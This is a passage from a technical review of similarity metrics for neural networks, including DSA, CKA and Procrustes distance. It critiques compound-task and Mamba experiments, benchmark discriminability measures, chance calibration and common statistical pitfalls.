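so each unit keeps four fifths of its previous activity at every step. The recurrent weights $W_{\text{rec}}$ connect the units to each other, and the input weights $W_{\text{in}}$ carry signals in from outside. The input $u_t$ contains the stimuli, a rule signal that identifies the current task, and a fixation signal that drops to 0 when it is time to respond.

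Apart from noise, the input stays constant within each period of a trial (stimulus, memory, response), so each period is a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. A dynamical motif is the motion around a set of fixed points that performs one computation. For example, a ring attractor can store a direction.

Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two periods or two tasks share a motif by changing one input into the other in steps of 5 per cent and locating the fixed points at every step. If the relevant fixed point moved smoothly and kept its stability, they counted the motif as shared. In a network that had to remember a direction and then point in it, the ring attractor of the memory period became the ring attractor of the response period by rotating smoothly from directions in state space that don't affect the output into directions that do.

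Networks were then trained on two memory tasks, which required pointing towards the remembered stimulus (MemoryPro) or in the opposite direction (MemoryAnti). During the stimulus, the network's state moved to a different stable fixed point in each task. After the stimulus, the networks used the same ring attractor for both tasks. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

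In the networks that learned all 15 tasks, groups of units were active for similar computations in different tasks. Silencing one such group impaired the tasks that needed its computation and mostly spared the others. For example, silencing the units for opposite responses barely moved the fixed points for MemoryPro. Some pairs of tasks had no motif in common, so sharing is less likely to be just a side effect of training one network on several tasks.

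Transfer experiments come closest to testing similarity metrics. Driscoll and colleagues pretrained networks on other tasks, then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the weights of its rule signal.

| Pretraining | Learning of MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| Two tasks that supply the opposite-response and memory motifs | About as fast and as good |
| Two tasks without the opposite-response motif | Slow and variable |
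| None | Slow, or no success |

Training on two relevant tasks worked about as well as training on 14, so the result depended on which motifs a network had learned rather than on the number of tasks. The networks without the opposite-response motif could still form one through the rule signal alone, while reusing the memory motif they already had. Frozen recurrent weights therefore limit a network's dynamics less than one might expect, because a new constant input can create new fixed points.

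These results concern tasks within one network. Across networks, the sharing of motifs was consistent, but the arrangement of fixed points varied. A similarity test also requires that two separately trained networks have similar dynamics if they learned the same motifs.

### The tasks and the training schedules

Guilhot and colleagues used four tasks. In each, the network receives two noisy numbers for 200 time steps and then has 25 steps to choose one of them.

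- In Pro, it chooses the number that was higher on average.
- In Anti, it chooses the lower one.
- In Delay, it chooses the higher one, but has to wait between the end of the stimulus and the response.
- In DelayAnti, the compound task, it chooses the lower one after a wait.

The wait lasted 25, 50 or 75 steps in training and 100 in testing. A separate input identified the task.

The reference networks learned DelayAnti from the start, with all their weights free to change. The other groups differed in what they learned beforehand and in which weights could change while they learned DelayAnti.

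| Group | Pretraining | Weights that change on DelayAnti | Predicted dissimilarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pretraining, frozen | Pro, Anti and Delay | Input weights | Lowest |
| Full pretraining, unfrozen | Pro, Anti and Delay | All | Lowest |
| Partial pretraining | Some of the three | Input weights | In between |
| Untrained | None | None | Highest |
| Input weights only | None | Input weights | No prediction |

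The reasoning is that frozen recurrent weights can contain only what the network learned in pretraining, so a partially pretrained network lacks some of the dynamics that DelayAnti needs and has to compensate through its input weights. Guilhot and colleagues did not predict which of the two fully pretrained groups would be closer to the reference, and they considered the earlier results too weak to support a prediction for the group that trained only its input weights.

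Every schedule had 72 networks, one for each combination of two architectures (a leaky RNN like the one above and a leaky GRU), three activation functions, two sizes (128 and 256 units), two learning rates and three batch sizes. Training ended when a network reached 99 per cent accuracy on each task, or after 50 epochs with 10,000 trials per task. The analysis included only networks that reached 99 per cent accuracy on DelayAnti, which were 91 per cent of all models.

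Maheswaranathan and colleagues had shown that the activation function and architecture strongly affect a network's geometry, so the researchers compared each network with the reference network of the same configuration. They recorded activity during the 200 steps of the stimulus, reduced it to 20 principal components, and computed CKA, Procrustes distance and DSA. For DSA they kept the settings from their Lorenz tests.

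### Which metrics recovered the order?

Only DSA put the groups in the predicted order. This alone would be weak evidence, because two of the 24 possible orders of the four groups with a prediction fit, so a metric that returned random scores would succeed once in 12 tries. The size of the differences between groups relative to their variability is stronger evidence. The table gives p-values, from t-tests corrected for multiple comparisons, for the difference between each group's dissimilarity to the reference and that of the fully pretrained, frozen group.

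| Metric | Untrained | Input weights only | Partial pretraining | Full pretraining, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, all networks | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.00032 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
| DSA, leaky GRUs | $2.2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0034 | 0.046 | 0.19 |
| DSA, leaky RNNs | 0.00037 | 0.00020 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| CKA, all networks | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Procrustes, all networks | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

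CKA and Procrustes distance did not even separate untrained networks from fully pretrained ones. DSA did so easily, but its evidence for the finer distinction between partial and full pretraining is much weaker. Guilhot and colleagues write that the pattern holds for both architectures, yet in the leaky RNNs this difference is not significant. (Splitting the networks in two also makes a real difference harder to detect, so this doesn't show that the leaky RNNs lack one.)

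The sizes of the differences also indicate that DSA mostly detected whether a network had been trained at all. With the fully pretrained, frozen networks as the reference instead, the median DSA score was 0.271 for the freely trained group, 0.341 for the partially pretrained group and 0.600 for the untrained group. The difference between the freely trained and partially pretrained groups was only about a fifth of the whole range.

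The tests may also have understated how well CKA and Procrustes distance separate the groups. Each configuration appears in every group, but the analysis compared the groups' distributions. For example, CKA dissimilarities might range from 0.2 to 0.8 across configurations, with the untrained network of each configuration always scoring 0.03 higher than the pretrained one. A test on matched configurations would detect this difference, but a comparison of distributions would miss it.

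### Does the prediction follow from the earlier finding?

None of the 15 tasks in the earlier study matches the compound task of Guilhot and colleagues. In the earlier study, an opposite response meant pointing the other way on a circle, and no task required choosing the weaker of two stimuli. Guilhot and colleagues also did not locate the fixed points of their own networks. It is therefore plausible, but only by analogy, that DelayAnti networks combine a delay motif with a motif for choosing the lower number.

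The two studies also froze different weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained only the weights of one rule signal, whereas Guilhot and colleagues left all the input weights trainable, including those for the stimuli. A network that has learned Delay but not Anti can therefore solve DelayAnti with its recurrent weights unchanged. Training can swap the input weights of the two stimuli and give DelayAnti the same rule weights as Delay. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.4, the network then behaves as if they were 0.4 and 0.7 and chooses the second, which is the lower of the real numbers and so the correct answer.

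Training could produce this solution, though it need not. If it did, a network pretrained on Delay alone would already have all the recurrent dynamics it needs, and there would be no reason to expect it to differ more from the reference than a fully pretrained network. A network pretrained only on Pro would never have learned to hold an answer over a delay. Reporting the partial schedules separately would show whether the difference from the reference depends on the missing motif or just on the amount of pretraining.

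The analysis window makes this harder to settle. The recordings stop when the stimulus ends, before the wait begins. Up to that point, Pro and Delay require the same thing of the network, as do Anti and DelayAnti. In the framework of Driscoll and colleagues, the wait is a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points, because the stimulus input is absent. The recordings thus leave out the period in which a delay motif would operate. A difference could still appear, since a network that expects a delay might already store its evidence in a more durable form during the stimulus, but the earlier study does not predict this. Recording the wait as well would be a simple remedy.

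DSA's order could also reflect how much training the recurrent weights received. They received none in the untrained group, some under partial pretraining and the most under full pretraining, where each epoch contained 30,000 trials. A metric that depended only on how far the recurrent weights had moved from their random starting values would give the same order. Pretraining networks for equally long on tasks not needed for DelayAnti could exclude this explanation. The transfer experiment had a control of this kind, in which some networks learned two tasks that lacked the relevant motif.

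The output weights were frozen along with the recurrent weights, so each network's activity had to fit fixed output weights. The input weights changed more to compensate, and DSA cannot distinguish a change in input from a change in internal dynamics. All the partially pretrained networks were frozen, and a partially pretrained group with free weights would have shown how much of the gap comes from freezing. DSA found no significant difference between the frozen and unfrozen networks with full pretraining, which is some evidence that the effect of freezing is small. But these networks had been trained on every part of the task and probably needed the smallest changes.

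Selection may also have narrowed the gap. The analysis excluded any partially pretrained network that could not learn DelayAnti through its input weights, and the dynamics of such networks might have differed most from the reference.

Networks also don't always combine what they have learned. *Task Representational Dynamics For Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks* trained RNNs on a task that requires combining rules across the phases of a trial. Performance on new combinations ranged from 38 to 90 per cent, depending on the initial weights. Handling new combinations is harder than learning DelayAnti with further training, but the results suggest checking each network for composition instead of assuming it from the training schedule.

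### Relating dissimilarity to accuracy

A metric could detect activity that has no effect on what a network does, so Guilhot and colleagues also asked whether networks with more dissimilar activity differed more in accuracy. They divided training into six windows, from 10–25 per cent of the epochs to 85–100 per cent. In each window they compared the networks of eight schedules with their reference networks, and took the median dissimilarity and the median difference in accuracy. The 72 configurations, eight schedules and six windows gave 3,456 pairs of values, to which they fitted a line that predicts dissimilarity from the difference in accuracy.

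| Metric | Slope | Dissimilarity at equal accuracy | R² | p-value of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.12–0.13 | $3.3\times10^{-47}$ |
| CKA | −0.08 | 0.49 | 0.013 | $1.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| Procrustes | −0.05 | 0.44 | 0.012 | $1.8\times10^{-5}$ |

DSA is the only metric whose score rises, as expected, with the accuracy gap between two networks. The fitted line predicts a DSA score of 0.40 for two equally accurate networks and 0.51 for two whose accuracies differ by 50 percentage points. The correlation is about 0.35, so the accuracy gap accounts for roughly an eighth of the variation in DSA scores. (The paper gives DSA's R² as 0.12 in the text and 0.13 in its table.)

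The p-values exaggerate the strength of this evidence. One reference network takes part in all eight comparisons for its configuration, in each of six windows. If it happens to have unusual dynamics, up to 48 pairs shift together. The windows also follow the same networks through time. As a severe correction, suppose the data were worth only 72 independent points, one per configuration. In a regression on a single variable,

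$$t^2 = (n-2)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2},$$

where $t$ is the test statistic for the slope and $n$ is the number of points. With $n = 72$, DSA's slope would have a p-value of about 0.003, while the p-values for CKA and Procrustes distance would exceed 0.3. DSA's positive slope is therefore unlikely to be a product of repeated measurements alone. The negative slopes of the other two metrics could easily be noise.

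By the same formula, DSA's p-value should be below $10^{-90}$ with 3,456 points and an R² of 0.12. The published R² and p-values for all three metrics instead fit about 1,500 points. Excluding networks or empty windows could explain the difference, but the regression apparently used fewer than half of the pairs.

A more serious problem is that the regression pools all schedules and windows. Suppose untrained networks had an accuracy gap of 0.4 and a DSA score of 0.6, and every other network had a gap of 0 and a score of 0.4. The fitted slope would be 0.5, even though dissimilarity and accuracy were unrelated within each group. Changes over time can also produce a slope. Guilhot and colleagues report that networks without pretraining start out similar to the reference and become less similar as the reference learns. An untrained network's accuracy gap grows over the same period because the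 reference improves and it doesn't. The slope would then mostly reflect the difference between trained and untrained networks. A regression that compared only networks with the same schedule in the same window could test whether DSA tracks accuracy beyond this difference.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure of computation. Two networks that both guess have an accuracy gap of 0, as do two that solve the task perfectly in different ways. Guilhot and colleagues argue that their tasks are too simple to allow several correct strategies, but acknowledge that future comparisons of metrics may need a more detailed account of behaviour. As in the static benchmarks, errors on individual trials would be more informative than overall accuracy.

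### Overlap between training schedules

The researchers also compared every pair of schedules to test whether dissimilarity falls as two schedules share more tasks. They measured overlap as the number of shared tasks divided by the number of distinct tasks across both schedules. For example, a network trained on Pro and DelayAnti has a 50 per cent overlap with one trained only on DelayAnti, and about 66 per cent with one trained on Pro, Delay and DelayAnti.

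| Metric | Change in dissimilarity per 10 points of overlap | R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | −0.048 | 0.52 | $1.1\times10^{-23}$ |
| CKA | −0.035 | 0.30 | $2.1\times10^{-12}$ |
| Procrustes | −0.035 | 0.40 | $6.2\times10^{-17}$ |

All three metrics were sensitive to overlap in this test, including the two that had failed to separate the training groups. DSA still had the steepest slope and the best fit. But the metrics distinguished only between no overlap, partial overlap and full overlap, and did not order the partly overlapping schedules.

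These R² values are not comparable with those for accuracy. By the formula above, each comes from a regression on about 140 points. Nine schedules form 36 pairs, which gives 2,592 comparisons across 72 configurations, so each point was presumably an average over many networks. Averaging removes differences between individual networks, which raises R² even if the underlying relationship is weak.

Conflicting predictions may explain the missing gradation more simply than insensitive metrics do. The overlap measure and the first test make opposite predictions, so even a perfect metric could not satisfy both. A fully pretrained network has learned four tasks and shares only DelayAnti with the reference, an overlap of 25 per cent. A network pretrained on one subtask overlaps with the reference by 50 per cent. If overlap determined similarity, the partially pretrained network should be closer to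 the reference, but the first test counts a metric as correct if it puts the fully pretrained network closer. The measure also gives an overlap of 100 per cent between the reference and the networks that trained only their input weights, although their recurrent weights are still random.

Tracking DSA over time avoids this conflict, because that analysis counts how many of the three subtasks a network practised before the comparison with the reference. As the reference learned, fully pretrained networks became more similar to it and networks without pretraining became less similar. CKA and Procrustes distance did not show this pattern. DSA again did not distinguish networks pretrained on one subtask from those pretrained on two. Guilhot and colleagues suggest that dynamics develop in discrete blocks instead of gradually. Alternatively, the number of subtasks may be the wrong quantity to vary.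 In the transfer experiment, two well-chosen tasks were as useful as 14, while two others of the same kind were less useful.

### The same test on Mamba

Guilhot and colleagues also ran the schedules on Mamba, a state space model from 2023. State space models update their hidden state by a linear rule, but in Mamba the coefficients of that rule depend on the current input. They trained 64 configurations per schedule, with one or two layers and hidden dimensions of 8 or 16. The models learned DelayAnti 2.7 times faster than the RNNs, and 99 per cent of them succeeded.

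The p-values below again compare each group with the fully pretrained, frozen group.

| Metric | Untrained | Input weights only | Partial pretraining | Full pretraining, unfrozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.75 | $2.7\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00062 | 0.40 |
| CKA | $1.3\times10^{-26}$ | $4.8\times10^{-31}$ | $6.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.22 |
| Procrustes | $2.1\times10^{-26}$ | $4.7\times10^{-34}$ | $6.7\times10^{-6}$ | 0.45 |

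Under DSA, untrained models were about as close to the reference as fully pretrained ones, and partially pretrained models were closer than either. Only the models that trained just their input weights were very different from the reference. Guilhot and colleagues take this to mean that Mamba learns simple tasks much like a reservoir network, such as the echo state networks mentioned earlier, which train only their readout. If Mamba's hidden state is rich enough from the start, training can adjust the later layers without changing the hidden state's dynamics. Models that could change only their input weights could not adjust those layers, so they had to alter the hidden state itself.

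This fits the DSA scores, but the other two metrics gave different results. CKA and Procrustes distance separated untrained from fully pretrained models with p-values near $10^{-26}$. CKA also showed little difference between untrained models and those that trained only their input weights (p = 0.046), which makes sense because the recurrent weights are random in both. Guilhot and colleagues describe reservoir-like learning as a pattern that only DSA identifies, but one could equally say that DSA misses the difference between trained and untrained Mamba models.

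Both may be right, since training could change the geometry of the hidden states without changing their dynamics. But the Mamba scores cannot confirm this, because the right answer for Mamba is unknown. The researchers blamed the metric when CKA did not produce the predicted order in RNNs, but when DSA did not produce it in Mamba, they concluded that Mamba learns differently. That conclusion assumes DSA is reliable on Mamba, which nobody had checked.

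DSA placed the models with trainable input weights far from the untrained models ($p = 1.2\times10^{-17}$), even though the recurrent weights were equally random in both groups. The difference must have come through the input. In Mamba, a changed input can alter the rule that updates the state or only drive the state along a different path, and DSA does not distinguish these cases.

One could test the reservoir hypothesis directly, without a similarity metric, by freezing Mamba's random hidden layers, training only the output layers, and checking whether accuracy still reaches 99 per cent. One could also measure how far the recurrent weights move in ordinary training. Guilhot and colleagues call their Mamba analysis exploratory and say it needs confirmation.

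### What later studies add

The finding about shared motifs has been widely used. Versteeg and colleagues included the 15 tasks in their benchmark because the shared structures make the networks easier to interpret. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* builds on the same finding to study how a second, modulating network might reconfigure dynamics between four related tasks. Neither study repeats the comparison between training schedules.

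The study of solution degeneracy and the simulations of Behrad and colleagues do not independently support the compound-task results, which were part of the reason the degeneracy study used DSA. The results also call for caution because DSA scored the conjugate pairs of Godara and colleagues as different. If two networks learned the same dynamics in differently distorted coordinates, DSA could show a difference between training schedules that was not caused by missing motifs.

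It is also unclear why CKA and Procrustes distance failed on the RNNs. Guilhot and colleagues speculate that DSA's robustness to noise helped it. Geometry may still be relevant to computation. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, propose that networks compute by changing the geometry of their representations over time, and describe the link between geometry and dynamics as poorly understood. If they are right, a geometric metric that tracked this change could succeed where one score for the whole stimulus period fails.

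*Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applied DSA to models trained on 12 cognitive tasks and averaged the scores over all tasks and pairs of random seeds. Using several seeds is better than using one network per configuration. But each trial had only six time points, compared with 200 in the compound-task test, so DSA's success in that test is weak evidence that it is reliable with so few. Averaging also hides which tasks the dynamics differ on. If two models had identical dynamics on 11 tasks and a DSA distance of 0.6 on the twelfth, their average distance would be 0.05.

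## Judging whether a benchmark separates good metrics from bad ones

DSA recovered the predicted order in the compound-task test, while CKA and Procrustes distance did not. This result favours DSA only if the test is discriminative, meaning that metrics of different quality reliably get different results on it. A test can fail to be discriminative even when a metric correctly separates the systems in it.

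A test gives no reason to prefer one metric over another if every metric passes it or every metric fails it. All three metrics passed the sorting test with Lorenz attractors, which shows that they can all separate systems but not which one is better. Every metric failed the corrupted-image test of Ding and colleagues, so that test doesn't help choose between them either.

A test can fail to separate metrics because its pass mark is too strict. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) compared image classifiers with altered copies that compute exactly the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit of a ReLU network and halving the weights out of it doubles the unit's activity but leaves the network's output unchanged. Eight metrics returned a score for such copies, and all eight would fail a test that required a perfect score. But CKA gave the copies a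 similarity of 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for two different architectures and 0.01 to 0.06 for a trained network and a randomly initialised one. A test that measured how well each metric separates the copies from different networks could therefore still rank the metrics. The strict test could also rank them if it included PWCCA, which was not among the eight and which Armenta notes is unaffected by this kind of rescaling.

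### d′ and other measures of separation

The usual measure of separation is d′ (read "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average similarity of pairs that should match, $\mu_0$ is the average for pairs that should differ, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group. If one metric's averages are 0.90 and 0.85 and its $\sigma$ is 0.01, its d′ is 5. If another metric's averages are 0.90 and 0.50 and its $\sigma$ is 0.40, its d′ is 1. The gap between the second metric's averages is eight times as large, but its two groups of scores overlap heavily.

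Other measures can lead to the opposite conclusion. The contrastive ratio divides the gap by the sum of the two averages and ignores the spread. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen differing pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table assumes that the scores follow bell curves on a scale with no upper limit.

| Measure of separation | 0.90 and 0.85, spread 0.01 | 0.90 and 0.50, spread 0.40 |
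|---|---|---|
| d′ | 5 | 1 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.9998 | 0.76 |
| Contrastive ratio | 0.03 | 0.29 |

A researcher can also raise d′ without improving a metric. If matching pairs score 0.7 and 0.9 and differing pairs score 0.3 and 0.5, d′ is 4. Replacing every score above 0.6 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes d′ infinite, even though the new scores contain less information. ROC-AUC is 1 before and after the change, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

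When the known answer is a ranking of several systems rather than a split into two groups, rank correlation is the natural measure. It works for metrics with different scales, but it doesn't show how much the scores differ.

Any of these measures can look good by luck when there are few systems. A permutation baseline shows how often that happens. The researcher repeatedly shuffles the group labels, recomputes the measure each time, and counts how often the shuffled labels do at least as well as the real ones. The researcher must shuffle labels across whole systems rather than individual pairs, because one unusual system affects every pair it belongs to. Six networks can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.1. If the nine Lorenz examples formed three groups of three, there would be 280 possible splits, and the p-value could be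 as low as 0.004.

### Separating families of vision models

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) ranked metrics by how well they separate families of image models. They used 35 models from six families, all trained on ImageNet-1k photographs. Four of the families were convolutional networks and Transformers, each trained either with category labels or without. The other two were hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. For each model, the researchers recorded activations from the layer before the output.

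The comparison included RSA and three metrics that map one model's units onto the other's. Linear predictivity allows any linear map, and Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. Soft matching, the strictest, matches individual units and allows fractional matches when the two models have different numbers of units.

| Metric | d′ | Silhouette | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 |
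| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter metrics separate families better. The three mapping metrics fall in that order, but three metrics would fall in any given order by chance one time in six. RSA fits the rule less well, because it came first even though it ignores rotations, as Procrustes does. The size of soft matching's advantage over Procrustes also depends on how separation is measured. The advantage is 0.56 in d′ but only 0.0015 in ROC-AUC.

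The families are small and uneven. Four of them have only four models each, so each has six within-family pairs. All four convolutional networks trained without labels use the ResNet-50 architecture, while those trained with labels range from AlexNet to ResNet-152. The separation between these two families may therefore be due as much to architecture as to training.

In ranking the metrics, Wu and colleagues also assume that models from one family should cluster, though they acknowledge that models from different families may converge on similar representations. If they do, a metric that detects the convergence will score lower. Ostrow and colleagues made the opposite assumption in their flip-flop test, where DSA did well because a classifier could not identify the networks' architectures from its scores. The same result would count as a failure in Wu and colleagues' ranking. A high d′ is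 evidence of a metric's quality only if the group labels reflect the kind of similarity the researcher has chosen to measure.

*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, added linear CKA, which had a d′ of 3.91, and a test on brain scans of four people who viewed the same 1,000 photographs. In this test, a good metric should score the same visual region in two people as more similar than two different regions. Metrics that preserve geometry or the tuning of individual units again did better than linear predictivity. This makes it less likely that the pattern depends on how the researchers defined model families.

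The follow-up also merged the scores of several metrics into one, which separated the families more sharply than any single metric did. But the merging procedure strengthens links that several metrics support and suppresses weak ones, so some of the gain could come from sharpening the scores, as with the cut at 0.6 above, rather than from better information about the models.

### Comparing the metrics themselves

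To show that one metric is better than another, a researcher needs to estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two metrics' results. Ding and colleagues did this by bootstrapping their 100 language models, which had different fine-tuning seeds. They drew 100 models with replacement, took the most accurate one as the reference, and computed each metric's rank correlation with performance. Repeating this 2,000 times gave a distribution of differences for each pair of metrics. They counted a difference as significant if its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded 0.

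Both metrics must use the same resample, because an odd model will usually shift both results in the same direction. If each rank correlation has a standard error of 0.08, the standard error of their difference is 0.11 when the two estimates vary independently, but only 0.04 when they have a correlation of 0.9. A difference of 0.09 is convincing only in the second case.

The benchmark also needs some metrics whose relative quality nobody disputes. A researcher can make them by damaging an existing metric, for example by running DSA on recordings with shuffled time points or by adding random noise to each CKA score. If the damaged DSA does as well as the original, the benchmark is not testing dynamics. A metric that responds only to the overall size of the activity would also be useful, since it should do badly on any test of computation.

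### When the choice of conditions matters more

Khaous and Wisniewski argue that researchers have paid too much attention to metrics and too little to what the metrics are used to compare. In their vowel study, the result depended heavily on which categories they compared, but hardly on how many. Increasing the number of categories from five to 28 changed the gap between pre-trained models and spectral features by only 0.005.

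Their results also show that the choice of systems can hide differences between metrics. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. But 11 of the 27 were controls (nine networks with random weights and an image model run at two frame rates), and without them the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. Every metric can distinguish a trained speech model from a random network, so a benchmark with many such comparisons will make metrics look interchangeable.

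The claim that conditions matter more than metrics holds for the size of the gap, but not always for rankings. For the 16 representations that were not controls, Khaous and Wisniewski compared the effect of each choice on the ranking in English:

| What changed | Rank correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| The metric, from RSA to Procrustes | 0.64 |
| The categories, with 14 in each set | 0.84 |
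| The categories, with 5 in each set | 0.31 |

With 14 categories, changing the metric altered the ranking more than changing the categories did. The reverse was true only with very few categories. The ranking in a benchmark of dynamics with a handful of attractors may likewise depend more on the choice of attractors than on the metric, although the vowel results don't establish this.

Coarse categories can also make a benchmark less discriminative. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. A strong speech model's lead over its random counterparts fell from 0.317 to 0.224. A benchmark that put every kind of fixed-point attractor into one group could have a similar problem, since a metric would no longer have to tell those kinds apart.

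### Calibrating scores against chance

A similarity score of 0.6 means little if unrelated systems would score 0.5 by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that this chance level depends on network size.

One such factor is width, the number of units, which also causes CKA's small-sample bias. For two independent sets of Gaussian noise with $d$ units each and $n$ samples, the expected CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or about 0.5 when there are as many units as samples. The chance level is much lower for metrics based on whether each sample has the same nearest neighbours in both systems. With $k$ nearest neighbours, the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 samples.

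Network depth can also raise the reported similarity score. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 2-layer networks have four pairs of layers to compare, while two 128-layer networks have 16,384. If the scores are all due to chance, the highest of 16,384 will usually exceed the highest of four.

To calibrate a score, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the rows of one system, which breaks the pairing between the two. They recompute the score for each of 200 shuffles and take a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated systems would exceed at most 5 per cent of the time. For a metric whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

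$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right).$$

Suppose two wide networks have a similarity of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50, while two narrow ones have a similarity of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.05. Calibration changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.42, so the narrow pair now ranks higher. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the analyst applies each shuffle to all layers at once and recomputes the maximum. Calibrating each pair of layers separately did not remove the effect of depth.

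Calibration weakened the evidence, on two of three metrics, that image and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. The correlation between the language models' performance ranking and their linear CKA with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the nearest-neighbour metric it stayed near 0.85. Even if ten or more metrics had agreed on the original trend, they could still have shared the same bias.

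Khaous and Wisniewski found that choosing the best layer also matters in speech models, where it accounted for 46 per cent of the reported margin between deep models and single-layer baselines.

Calibration by shuffling assumes that the rows are exchangeable, but successive states of a trajectory are not. Two unrelated signals that change slowly can easily look similar by chance over a short recording. Shuffling the time points makes the signals change quickly, which removes this chance similarity and sets the threshold too low. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped samples need shuffles that preserve the grouping. For recurrent networks, this could mean shuffling whole trials.

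Shuffling trials does not give a chance level for DSA, because DSA never pairs the two systems' trials and its score would not change. A researcher could instead build the chance level from systems with unrelated dynamics but similar noise, speed and number of units.

### Optimising data for a high score

A score well above chance can still be misleading. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* tests this by gradually changing random numbers to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys. During this process, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the artificial data to see how much information the data contained about the monkeys' task.

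On one set of recordings, from a part of the frontal cortex involved in eye movements, data with a CKA similarity near 1 still contained less information about the task than the real recordings. The same happened with linear regression without cross-validation, and with some versions of regression that used cross-validation and regularisation.

No single threshold marked a good score. The researchers looked for the similarity at which the classifier had gained 90 per cent of the accuracy above chance that it reached on the real recordings. For one data set, this ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the metric. For Procrustes, a score above 0.5 could be enough on one data set, while another required more than 0.8. (These Procrustes scores are angles rescaled so that 1 means identical.)

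The explanation is the same as for CKA's slow response to deleted components: its score depends mostly on the directions with the most activity. Suppose the recordings vary along two directions, with variances of 10 and 1, and the smaller one carries the monkey's choice. If noise of equal variance replaces that direction, CKA similarity is approximately

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+1^2} \approx 0.99,$$

because CKA squares the variances. The corresponding ratio without squares is $10/11 \approx 0.91$, which becomes 0.73 on the rescaled Procrustes scale. Losing all information about the choice therefore costs 0.01 under CKA and 0.27 under Procrustes.

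The researchers also optimised two metrics at once to see which combinations of scores are possible. On the data set they tested, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse. If the same holds elsewhere, a benchmark gains little by testing whether CKA is also high for two systems with a high Procrustes score.

Artificial data of this kind can show what a score fails to guarantee, but not how often trained networks get high scores for the wrong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that the results also depend partly on the optimiser. They treated time points as separate samples, so the study provides no evidence about DSA. A natural extension would be to start with a network that produces random time series, optimise its equations until the DSA distance between its time series and a ring attractor is close to 0, then check whether the network has a ring of fixed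 points. Optimising the recordings directly wouldn't allow this check, because a recording alone has no fixed points.

### How a benchmark can mislead

Tuning a metric on the same test used to judge it gives it an unfair advantage. Guilhot and colleagues chose DSA's 33 delays and interval of 6 by how well DSA performed on their attractor test. They sampled ten values of each setting, narrowed the range around the best two, and repeated this twice. If 30 settings were equally good and differed only by independent noise, the best would still appear about two standard deviations better than average. CKA and Procrustes had no settings to tune, so they did not get this advantage.

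Guilhot and colleagues consider the risk of overfitting low. They argue that all three metrics already capture the predictions of the attractor test, and they report that other settings did not change the results qualitatively. The first argument doesn't rule out that tuning produced the small differences between metrics, and a comparison depends on those differences. However, they kept the same settings for the recurrent networks, so the compound-task test evaluates settings chosen elsewhere. DSA's advantage did not shrink in that test, whereas an advantage due to tuning typically shrinks on new systems.

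Shared inputs can make unrelated systems look alike. Suppose nine tenths of the variance of one unit in each of two networks comes from a common input, and the rest is independent. The two units have a correlation of 0.9 and a CKA similarity of 0.81, even if the networks process the input in completely different ways. Shuffling does not reveal this problem, because it breaks the link to the common input along with everything else. High similarity between untrained and trained networks is a sign of it. Giving each network different inputs removes the problem for metrics that do not need paired inputs, and InputDSA is designed to account for the inputs directly.

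Differences in scale can make one metric look more sensitive than another. In the vowel study, the gap between pre-trained speech models and simple spectral features was 0.047 under RSA, 0.029 under CKA and 0.012 under Procrustes, which makes RSA look about four times as sensitive as Procrustes. Khaous and Wisniewski divided each gap by the distance between that metric's scores for random networks and for a perfect match. The rescaled gaps were 9.4, 8.7 and 6.7 per cent, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. If this kind of rescaling changes a ranking of metrics, the original ranking depended on their scales.

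Treating dependent samples as independent makes results look more certain than they are. In the mixture test of Guilhot and colleagues, for example, each pairing of attractors appears 200 times with different noise. If most of the variation lies between pairings, counting every comparison as independent makes the standard error about 14 times too small. The 42 pairings are not independent either, since each attractor appears in 12 of them. A sign of this error is a p-value that keeps shrinking as the researcher adds noise samples but no new attractors. Dropping one attractor at a time shows whether the result depends on a single one.

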